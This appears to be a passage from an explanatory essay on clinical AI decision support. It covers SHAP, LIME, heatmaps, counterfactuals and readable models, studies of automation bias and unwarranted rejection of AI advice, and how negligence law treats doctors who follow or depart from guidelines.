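The invented model with findings A and B shows what this leaves out. Its log-odds are −3 for a patient with neither finding, −2 for a patient with one, and −3.5 for a patient with both. The points score advises treating the patient with both findings, and the model advises against it. If a missing input counts as an absent finding, the calculation for that patient is short:

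| Order of joining | Change when A joins | Change when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | +1 | −1.5 |
| B, then A | −1.5 | +1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The shares add up correctly, since −3 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −3.5. But a doctor who saw −0.25 beside each finding would think that each one slightly lowers the risk. A simpler model with no interaction, with log-odds of −3 − 0.25A − 0.25B, would produce the same display for this patient. For a patient with only finding A, that model gives a risk of 3.7%, and the hospital would not treat her, whereas the actual model gives 11.9%, and the hospital would treat her. Averaging +1 and −1.5 hides the interaction that caused the conflict.

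SHAP can also compute values for pairs of inputs, which would reveal the interaction here. But a model with many inputs has too many pairs to look through, and it may depend on larger combinations.

The shares also depend on how SHAP handles the inputs withheld from the model. It usually fills them in with values from a sample of patients and averages the results. If half the sample had finding A and half had finding B, independently, each share would be −0.44 instead of −0.25 for the same model and patient. An exact calculation for the 46 inputs in the pneumonia records would cover about 70 trillion sets of inputs, so for most kinds of model the software estimates the shares.

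Another popular method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), makes altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The copies most like the patient count most. For the patient with both findings, the closest copies are those that lack one of them. A sum fitted only to these copies and the patient's own data gives each finding −1.5, six times the Shapley value. Both numbers are valid, but LIME's measures a finding's effect in this patient, who also has the other finding, while the Shapley value averages that with the finding's effect in a patient without the other.

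### Heatmaps

For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the regions that influenced the output. Pe and colleagues describe the common versions. The later layers of an image network contain grids of numbers, each marking where a learned feature appears in the picture. The original method multiplies each grid by the weight that connects it to the diagnosis, then adds the grids together. Grad-CAM works on more kinds of network because it replaces those weights with gradients, which measure how much the score for the diagnosis would change if the numbers in the grid changed slightly. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies the gradients and the grid cell by cell.

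The choice of heatmap variant can change what the doctor sees. Pe and colleagues cite work on lung scans in which HiResCAM located the abnormalities while Grad-CAM highlighted irrelevant anatomy. They also compared several variants on their own fracture model by altering parts of the X-rays and measuring the change in the model's confidence. On two of their three measures, a random heatmap did about as well as the best real ones. Only the third measure, which blends chosen pixels into their surroundings, clearly separated the random heatmap from the best real ones.

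Even an accurate heatmap shows only where the network responded, not what it responded to. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over the lower lung can't tell from it whether the network responded to infection, fluid or a wire lying across the chest. A cardiologist who sees a patch on the end of the T wave in a heart tracing has to guess whether the wave's height, width or timing mattered.

Pe and colleagues propose showing two maps side by side, one for "fracture" and one for "no fracture". When a doctor and the network disagree, this is more useful than a single map, because a doctor who sees no fracture can also see what the network found to support her view. They compared the maps with the regions that four radiologists marked on 27 X-rays with fractures. This tests whether the maps point to the right place, but it doesn't test whether doctors decide better with two maps than with one.

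### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would change the advice. For the patient with both findings, it would be "the model would advise treatment if finding A were absent". Removing a finding can never move the points score towards treatment, so the doctor can see at once where the model and the score differ, which the Shapley values do not show.

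For the man with the kidney infection, the software might show that it would have recommended two litres if the earlier heart scan had been normal. The doctor would then know what to check. But several counterfactuals can be true at once. The advice might also have changed if the man had been ten years younger or his lactate slightly higher, and somebody has to decide which to display.

A counterfactual also describes the model rather than the patient. A pneumonia model trained on the old records would predict a higher risk for an asthmatic patient if the asthma entry were removed. That counterfactual would be accurate about the model, but it would not mean that asthma was protecting the patient.

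Counterfactuals are harder to produce for images because changing a few pixels means nothing to a doctor. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (Metta, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) used a second neural network to generate artificial images, some supporting the classifier's diagnosis and others serving as counterexamples. A dermatologist can compare these with the real lesion, but she then depends on a second opaque network to produce realistic images.

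### What each method can answer

| Method | Did the model use a fact the guideline leaves out? | Is that fact causal? | Does the patient resemble the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Partly: it lists influential inputs but can hide combinations | No answer | No answer |
| Heatmap | Partly: it shows where, not what | No answer | No answer |
| Counterfactual | Yes, for the inputs it changes | No answer | No answer |
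| Readable model | Yes | No answer, though experts can see the term and question it | Only if developers publish how many patients each term rests on |

The column on causes is empty because these methods analyse only the model. To find out whether a weak heart makes fluid harmful, researchers need a trial, or at least good knowledge of how doctors treated such patients in the past.

The software could fairly easily run a separate calculation to count the training patients who resembled this man, with sepsis, a weak heart and a similar lactate. The doctor should treat the advice very differently if the count is three than if it is 3,000. Some systems come close to this by retrieving similar past cases.

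### Heatmaps from biased models

Experiments can test whether explanations help people notice a model's errors only if the model sometimes makes them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice, a limitation noted in its discussion. Such a study cannot distinguish a persuasive explanation from an informative one.

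Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, avoided this problem by deliberately building bad models. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. Six of the descriptions came with a model's predictions. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

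Some predictions came from a reasonable model and others from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports how their accuracy changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
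| Reasonable | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost with the biased models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for the age-biased model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought these explanations were obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

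One likely reason is that a clinician who doesn't know what a heatmap represents won't be alarmed when it highlights a collarbone. She may take the colours as a rough guide to where the image was informative and ignore the odd ones. The study used an online survey, and clinicians who had worked with one model for months might notice more. But the errors in the study were crude, and a real model's faults are likely to be subtler.

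### Physicians and laypeople judging skin images

A newer study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared four kinds of explanation, including text from a language model. It was first released as a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) covers the published version, and the main figures it gives match the preprint's.

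In one experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether a mole was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or harmless. The researchers selected the images so that the AI was right about exactly ten of the 12. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Depending on the group, they saw nothing more, a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V. AI raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The changes in percentage points were:

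| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The explanations made people follow the AI more without helping them tell its good advice from its bad. Written text had the best overall results only because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same, text would do better than no explanation as long as the AI was right in more than about 58% of cases. Where a model and a guideline disagree about patients, the model may well be right less often than that, as Queen of Hearts was for the Swedish patients that only it flagged.

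The system showed only similar images whose labels matched its own prediction, so a user who disputed that prediction could not see whether equally similar moles had the opposite diagnosis.

In the other experiment, which was much harder, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin disease. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases, and AI added 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone added 25.8 points and the written explanation added 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, but the difference between 25.8 and 17.7 points could easily be due to chance.

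Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. Expertise is probably part of the reason, because medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong predictions could not have lowered their accuracy much. A fairer test would use cases that physicians usually diagnose correctly on their own.

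The written explanations did help physicians in one way, by making their confidence track their accuracy more closely. The correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask for another opinion. But the benefit depended partly on timing. The share of physicians who were never right when the AI was wrong was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's advice and written explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first.

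The physicians had only a photograph, with no history or chance to examine the patient. Xu and colleagues also note that their prompt may have made the language model sound more confident. The wider evidence is limited too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of imaging models, and it calls the field "methodologically fragile". Methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model often improved clinicians' impressions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations that used examples or named medical concepts had somewhat better support.

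### When clinicians ask for an explanation

Interview studies suggest that clinicians don't always want explanations. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina a mock-up of software that predicts whether a patient's treatment will stop controlling the virus. The mock-up displayed LIME explanations of the risk. One participant said they might open the explanation if the software rated a patient as high risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low. They probably wouldn't open it if they agreed with the software.

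In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) report similar views from seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. The team's tool warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. The paper reports that senior clinicians would look at explanations mainly when an alert differed from what they expected, while junior staff might also use them to learn. Senior clinicians would therefore use explanations mostly in the cases where a misleading one can do the most damage.

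Rahman and colleagues also showed the clinicians two explanations of the same alert, produced by different methods. For one patient, the top factor from the first method matched the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but none of the factors from the second method did. The clinicians were largely untroubled by this, since they would examine the patient either way and cared more about whether the alert was right. That attitude is sensible for an alert, which only draws attention to a patient. It would be less reassuring with the fluid software, because the doctor has to decide whether to follow its advice. The alerts in these scenarios were also all correct, and Rahman and colleagues want future studies to test predictions that conflict with clinicians' expectations.

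In the HIV interviews, two clinicians treated a factor's share of the prediction as the amount of risk that an intervention would remove. One imagined a patient with a 67% risk of treatment failure, with 20 points from drug use, 15 from missed medication and 15 from homelessness, and said that social workers could then look for housing. The other said that if half the risk came from a lack of transport, they would fix that first. LIME does not estimate how much an intervention would change the risk. Housing might lower it by 15 points, by more, or hardly at all if an untreated addiction is causing both the homelessness and the missed doses.

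The clinicians may still be right about housing. One of them explained that a patient without an address has nowhere to receive medication. A colleague can check this causal reason, which came from the clinician rather than the software.

### Models that people can read directly

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. She pointed out that an explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because it would then be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. The two shares of −0.25 are a small example, because they do not show the −2.5AB that a doctor could find by reading the formula.

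Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age and blood pressure, many different models tend to fit the data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. The pneumonia and readmission results support her, since readable models matched the opaque ones in both. The HIV software, a random forest of 500 to 1,000 decision trees, also uses inputs of this kind, such as viral load and number of visits. Developers of such a tool could train a readable model on the same records and publish the accuracy of both models.

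Images are the harder case, and the evidence from retinal photographs is mixed. Models that used human-defined measurements performed as well as a large neural network on one collection, but on other eyes they identified patients' sex somewhat less accurately than a network did. Readable models may therefore lose some accuracy, though less than supporters of opaque models often assume.

One compromise is to have a network find features that doctors already name, then apply a simple rule to make the diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that 14 dermatologists helped to train by annotating 3,611 skin images. The system looks for recognised characteristics of melanoma, outlines where it finds each one, and diagnoses the disease if it detects at least two. The detection remains opaque, but a doctor can look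 at the lesion and dispute a characteristic. The researchers tested the system with 116 clinicians, and the title presents trust and confidence as the main benefit, though neither would help a patient if the diagnosis were wrong.

A slightly less accurate model can be the better choice if doctors can read it and catch its mistakes. Suppose an opaque model is right about 90 of 100 patients and a readable one about 88. A doctor who corrects three of the readable model's 12 errors, without adding any of her own, gets 91 right, one more than if she had always followed the opaque model. It is uncertain whether doctors would manage this, since most of those who saw the heatmaps of bones did not recover their accuracy despite a clear warning.

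Reading the fluid software's formula would at least give the doctor something definite to check. If it subtracted 1.6 litres because of the heart scan from two years ago, she could repeat the ultrasound. A strong heartbeat would be a specific reason to set the advice aside. If the heartbeat was weak, she would still have to ask whether such patients do better with so little fluid.

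## What clinicians do when the advice conflicts

When the software recommends half a litre of fluid and the guideline suggests 2.1 litres, the doctor can follow the software or ignore it. She can also examine the man again, perhaps repeating the ultrasound, before she decides. She can compromise by giving one litre and watching his blood pressure, or she can ask a colleague. Philosophers disagree about which of these she ought to do, and researchers have begun to record what doctors actually do.

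A clinician can make two opposite errors in responding to a model's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. Unwarranted rejection is dismissing advice that was right. To count either error, researchers need a reference standard, which is a test or expert verdict that shows whether the advice was right. They can't tell how often either error occurred just from knowing that doctors accepted 80% of a model's recommendations.

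### Measuring the two errors

Automation bias is easy to overestimate because doctors also make mistakes without help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* therefore compared consultations in which the copilot displayed a wrong diagnosis with others in which it generated one but kept it hidden. Physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when it was displayed and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. Only the difference between these rates could be due to the advice, and with so few consultations it could also be due to chance.

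Other experiments found clearer harm. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after seeing made-up AI output. When the output was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose slightly. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* tested advice on antidepressants. Clinicians' accuracy score was 0.357 without advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. With correct advice it was only 0.384, a gain that chance could explain.

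Clinicians' rejection of good advice gets less attention, but it may be common in routine use. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* followed a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics and found that clinicians ignored many recommendations that would have helped. In a parallel study, clinicians said they had lost confidence in the tool when its responses didn't fit. Clinicians who notice bad advice may therefore protect that patient but pay less attention to good advice about later patients.

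### One recommendation, several options or a warning

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed experiment on sepsis treatment in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Their software searches old records for the 100 moments in other patients' care that most resemble the present one. It groups these by the treatment given and recommends the treatment whose recipients died least often. On the records of 6,928 patients, it scored better than the treating doctors overall, but it had no advantage for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems or for those whose plausible treatments differed widely.

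The researchers then wrote six complex cases based on real patients and recruited 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Each physician chose treatments for four to six of the cases, one of them without AI. For the others, they saw one of three kinds of AI advice, assigned at random: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis specialists had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's output, and a decision counted as optimal if they had given it their top rating.

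| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No kind of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over no advice, but giving a single recommendation did significantly better than naming options to avoid. Earlier research had suggested that less prescriptive advice would work better by protecting doctors' own reasoning.

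Surprisingly, physicians made good decisions more than half the time when they saw the advice, although it was worth following only a third of the time. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions after seeing it, compared with 8.0% when they hadn't. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good, which looks like automation bias. However, when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different number of vasopressors. These neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than more distant ones.

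Sivaraman and colleagues call this compromise "advice adaptation". It worked because the best treatment was often next to the poor recommendation on the treatment scale, which may be partly luck with only six cases. If the best treatment had been at the other end, moving towards the software's advice would have made decisions worse.

The researchers think that surprising advice led physicians to reconsider the patient, but the direct evidence for this is thin. Of the 158 physicians who left comments, seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder or reassess the case, and five of those seven were in the group given a single recommendation. One compared it to having someone watch over the decision. Warnings seemed to work less well. When the software warned against good treatments, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

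*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows more of the doctors' reasoning. In it, 25 fellows, doctors completing their specialist training, talked aloud through four complex sepsis cases, three of them with AI. In one case, 12 of the 19 fellows whose screen mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid from the body, considered giving them, compared with one of the six without AI. Nine of the 12 went on to prescribe them, so merely mentioning a treatment can change what doctors do.

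The fellows rarely accepted advice that contradicted their first assessment unless they found a reason of their own. One was puzzled by a prediction that the patient would do best without fluids or vasopressors, then realised that a sedative might be causing the low blood pressure. Another rejected similar advice and, while working out why, identified a possible kidney complication that called for a vasopressor. A colleague could check either reason, but the first doctor was trying to explain an output that may have been an error. Untreated patients are often those who need treatment least, so comparing past death rates can make doing nothing look safest. The same confounding produced the asthma rule, and a doctor may invent a plausible medical reason for advice that results from it.

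### Recoveries that contradicted the label

Doctors might still correct a bad model over time by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

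In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment and label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
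|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels influenced both the treatment and the ratings. In the first experiment, they led physicians to give the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, against 48% of the others. A physician who only noticed which group did better would have concluded that the AI was right. To see that it was wrong, she had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

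Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the system was untested. Doctors are also trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The evidence against the labels was weaker than it sounds. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and equal recovery rates in groups that small can't rule out a true difference of 20 percentage points.

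This defence doesn't work for the useless drug. A typical physician gave it to about 35 patients and withheld it from 25, and comparing the two groups would have put its effect near zero, give or take 24 points. Ratings of 47 and 68 are far outside that range. In both experiments, the average rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have judged the drug by how many treated patients got better, without subtracting those who would have got better anyway. People without medical training made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the study. Relying on bedside experience to expose a faulty sepsis model would be risky, since doctors at the bedside have no untreated group to compare and wait much longer for outcomes.

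### Stress echocardiograms in the PROTEUS trial

Experiments can give clinicians deliberately wrong advice, while records of routine care show how often real advice differs from the doctor's view. A stress echocardiogram uses ultrasound to film the heart at rest and under exertion, and a section of heart wall that moves poorly under stress suggests a narrowed coronary artery. The PROTEUS trial in the United Kingdom randomised patients to have their scans read either as usual or with a report from EchoGo Pro, an AI system. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) analysed 854 participants from the group with AI reports.

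Cardiologists and the software agreed on 512 patients and disagreed on 113. The software rejected another 222 scans for poor image quality, although cardiologists found only ten of all 854 scans inconclusive. The published agreement rate of 60% counts the rejected scans as disagreements. Among the 625 patients with two definite readings, agreement was 82%. But most readings were negative, so chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, given how often each called a scan positive. Cardiologists considered 115 of these 625 patients positive, and the software agreed on 38 of them. Some of the disagreement may arise because the cardiologists reported abnormal movement, while the software estimated the chance of a severe narrowing.

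Disagreement was more common for patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or known coronary disease. The analysis doesn't compare the readings with angiography, so it can't show which reading was right. It also doesn't report whether cardiologists changed their minds after seeing the software's report.

To learn how cardiologists respond, Mahdavi and colleagues surveyed 61 other consultants about hypothetical disagreements with AI tools in general. The consultants most often said they would order more tests, followed by asking a colleague and reviewing the patient's wider records. Few said they would do nothing. On average, they would want to be 69% confident that a patient had coronary disease before disregarding an AI that found none, and 65% confident that a patient did not have it before disregarding an AI that found it. These answers are sensible, but the general practitioners and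 the sepsis physicians were more easily swayed when they had a specific case to consider. Extra tests also cost money and carry risks, so a model whose output often conflicts with clinicians' judgement can cause harm even if nobody follows it.

### Learning or deference

The best evidence on behaviour over several years comes from radiologists who look for pulmonary embolism. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read at eight sites of one American health system, which introduced an AI detector at those sites between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists nearly always agreed when the detector found no clot. They rejected 30% of its flags during the first year but 12% by the second, and the rate roughly levelled off after that.

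Radiologists may have learned that the detector was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave both explanations open and add a third, that hospitals may encourage agreement to reduce missed diagnoses and legal risk. The rejection rate can't separate them. Suppose that 88 of every 100 flags are correct:

| Out of 100 flags | First year | Second year, after learning | Second year, after deference |
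|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags rejected | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong flags rejected | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Total rejected | 30 | 12 | 12 |

In this invented example, radiologists who learn still catch 10 of the 12 wrong flags, while those who defer catch only 4. Because most flags are correct, the radiologists who defer still make fewer errors overall than in the first year, 16 instead of 22, but more patients without a clot would receive blood thinners.

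To tell whether the radiologists had learned or were deferring to the AI, a hospital could have experts re-read a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's output. Learning would reduce rejections of correct flags only, whereas deference would reduce rejections of correct and wrong flags equally. The hospital could also hide the AI's output for some randomly chosen scans to see whether the radiologists' unaided skill had declined.

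The available records give only hints of what happens when radiologists and the detector disagree. Among patients who had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected a flag, the radiologist and the detector agreed on the second scan that there was no clot in 65% and that there was one in 31%. This might suggest that most rejections were right, but the published percentages fit a group of only about 26 patients, and a clot can dissolve or form between scans. The share of scans diagnosed as positive stayed near 10%, but accepting the extra flags would have added only about two diagnoses per 100 scans, which would be hard to see when the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%.

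Radiologists also varied widely around the average. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost no flags. Those who disagreed most rejected about 65% at first, 30% in the second year and 50% in the fifth. Agreement was highest, at 91%, among radiologists who opened the detector's highlighted image for about a quarter of its alerts. It was 81% both for those who hardly ever looked and for those who looked most often. These two groups may have reached the same rate for different reasons, the first by ignoring the detector and the second by checking it closely.

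### A sepsis alert and a dialysis catheter

In a case reported by Scientific American, an AI system at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, flagged a newly arrived woman for possible sepsis. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, an emergency nurse, to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. He refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument stepped in.

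Accounts of what followed differ. In the version reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the doctor ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports a slow infusion of fluids instead. According to the database's entry, *Incident 1374* (2026), the episode happened a few years before publication, and the description comes from the nurse. It gives only his side and does not include the patient's records.

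If the account is right, the alert may have been correct, since a woman on dialysis can have sepsis. The software predicted a risk, and the hospital's protocol turned that prediction into an order for fluid. The sepsis guideline is more flexible than the protocol seems to have been, because its advice on fluid volume is only conditional. Hart's refusal therefore conflicted with the hospital's order but not necessarily with the guideline. The doctor's choice of dopamine would be harder to reconcile with the guideline, because the current edition strongly recommends norepinephrine first.

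Hart had a reason that anyone at the bedside could check, but he still needed a doctor to settle the dispute. Most experiments on AI advice test one physician who is free to accept or reject it. A nurse who disagrees with an alert may also have to disobey a superior. In Hart's case, the alert and the protocol both supported the charge nurse, who had not found the catheter herself. A better explanation of the model's output would not have helped much, but a protocol that required staff to check for kidney failure before giving fluid might have.

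### Trainees

Trainees have less experience to draw on when challenging a model. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* compared how ear specialists and trainees diagnosed eardrum images before and after seeing AI advice. The first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. When it did, professors switched to the AI's diagnosis 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%.

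The trainees' greater willingness to switch was justified here. Across all levels, clinicians reached the correct diagnosis in 96% of cases when they accepted the advice and in only 32% when they rejected it. Even the professors were right in just 11 of their 26 rejections, and the published counts imply that junior residents were right in eight of 48. Because the model was so accurate, unwarranted rejection did more damage than automation bias, but the same habits would have hurt the trainees more if the model had been worse. Medical students in the dermatology experiment had also relied on AI more than physicians did.

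AI advice may affect clinicians' later skills as well as their immediate accuracy. The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) distinguishes "deskilling", losing an ability, from "never-skilling", failing to develop it, and "mis-skilling", learning the wrong lessons from a flawed tool. A junior resident who accepts a correct AI diagnosis of an ear disease may learn to recognise the disease or only to rely on the software. The ear study did not test the residents later without AI, so it can't show which happened.

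Teachers face a related problem when a student's plan differs from the software's. Heslin (2026), in *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, asks how an educator should decide which one to treat as authoritative and proposes a framework for teaching from such cases. The paper's scenarios are invented, so they are not evidence that the framework works. Teachers can have trainees commit to a diagnosis before seeing the software's advice, which several fellows in the sepsis study wanted to do. This also gives the teacher a record of what the trainee thought independently.

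### When the advice contradicts a guideline

Nearly all of this evidence concerns disagreements between software and clinicians, rather than between software and guidelines. The radiologists and cardiologists disagreed with software about what a scan showed, and a guideline can't determine whether a particular scan contains a clot. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues used an invented disease, so the physicians had no guideline for it. Sivaraman and colleagues chose sepsis cases in which several treatments were defensible, and judged the decisions by the views of five specialists. Doctors who overruled the software in any of these studies were relying on their own judgement, without a guideline panel's published reasons to support them.

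Agreement with a guideline also doesn't guarantee agreement with doctors. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a language model's advice on breathing support in 20 cases. They judged 95% of its recommendations consistent with the relevant guidelines but agreed with only 65%. In at least six cases, therefore, the physicians disagreed with advice that followed the guideline, and measuring adherence alone would have missed this. They also found important information missing in six cases and errors in the explanation in three.

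The observations and interviews in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* come closest to addressing guideline conflicts. Besides testing the fellows, the researchers joined six intensive care teams on their rounds and interviewed some of the clinicians. Clinicians described starting fluids, vasopressors and antibiotics at the first suspicion of sepsis, as guidelines and hospital rules direct. For such decisions, they wanted AI to confirm what they were doing and did not expect it to offer anything new. They were more open to its advice where guidelines leave room for judgement, such as on how much more fluid to give later or when to withdraw treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to change decisions that a guideline already governs.

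If that is right, clinicians will mostly reject a model that contradicts a firm recommendation, even when the model has found something the panel missed. But these were stated preferences from a small group. The studies of wrong advice suggest that doctors can follow advice more readily than they expect, and none of those studies recorded what doctors did when a model contradicted a strong guideline recommendation.

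## Liability, regulation and what the patient is told

A doctor who departs from a guideline may have to defend the decision in court. Suppose the doctor treating the man with the kidney infection follows the software and gives him half a litre of fluid, and he dies. If his family sues her for negligence, they have to show that she owed him a duty of care, that her treatment fell below the legal standard, and that this caused his death.

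Since the 1957 Bolam case, English courts have held that a doctor meets the standard of care if a responsible body of doctors would accept what she did as proper. Since the Bolitho case in 1997, that body's opinion must also withstand logical analysis. American courts generally ask what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done. In both countries, each side usually calls expert witnesses to say what proper care was.

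Courts treat a guideline as evidence of proper care, not as the legal standard. A doctor can therefore depart from a guideline without being negligent, and can be negligent for following one that plainly did not suit her patient. The strength of the recommendation should also matter. The sepsis panel's advice on fluids is only conditional, so a doctor can more easily defend giving less fluid than withholding antimicrobials in septic shock.

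### Following or rejecting the model

If the patient comes to no harm, there is normally no negligence claim, however poor the decision was, although an employer or professional regulator may still object. If he does come to harm, the arguments depend on what the model advised and what the doctor did:

| Model's advice | Doctor's choice | Family's likely argument | Doctor's likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
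| Agrees with guideline | Follows both | This patient needed an exception | The panel's published reasons |
| Agrees with guideline | Rejects both | She ignored the guideline and the software | A fact about the patient, such as a weak heart |
| Departs from guideline | Follows the model | She abandoned accepted care and can't say why | The model's record, plus any reason of her own |
| Departs from guideline | Follows the guideline | The software warned her | The panel's reasons, and no stated reason to depart |

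The doctor who gave half a litre is in the third row. Her expert witness has to tell the court that responsible doctors would have done the same, and explain the logic. "The software advised it" is a poor explanation unless somebody can show that the software is reliable for patients like him. A doctor who gave 2.1 litres could rely on the panel's trials and reasoning, even if the software later proved right.

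Good evidence of a model's performance can make up for its failure to give reasons. A doctor who called the catheter team for the woman flagged by Queen of Hearts could cite the Swedish study, in which 43% of such patients had a blocked artery. There are no comparable figures for the fluid software.

The family also has to prove causation, which is difficult when the medical evidence is weak. Suppose that 36 of 100 similar patients die with half a litre of fluid and 30 die with 2.1 litres. If the larger volume harms nobody who would otherwise have lived, it would have saved six of the 36 who died, or 17%. An English claimant usually has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the death, so on statistics alone the smaller volume would have to more than double the risk. Some American states also award damages for a lost chance of survival. A doctor who follows an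 AI's unexplained departure from the guideline is easier to criticise than one who follows the guideline, but she won't necessarily lose the case.

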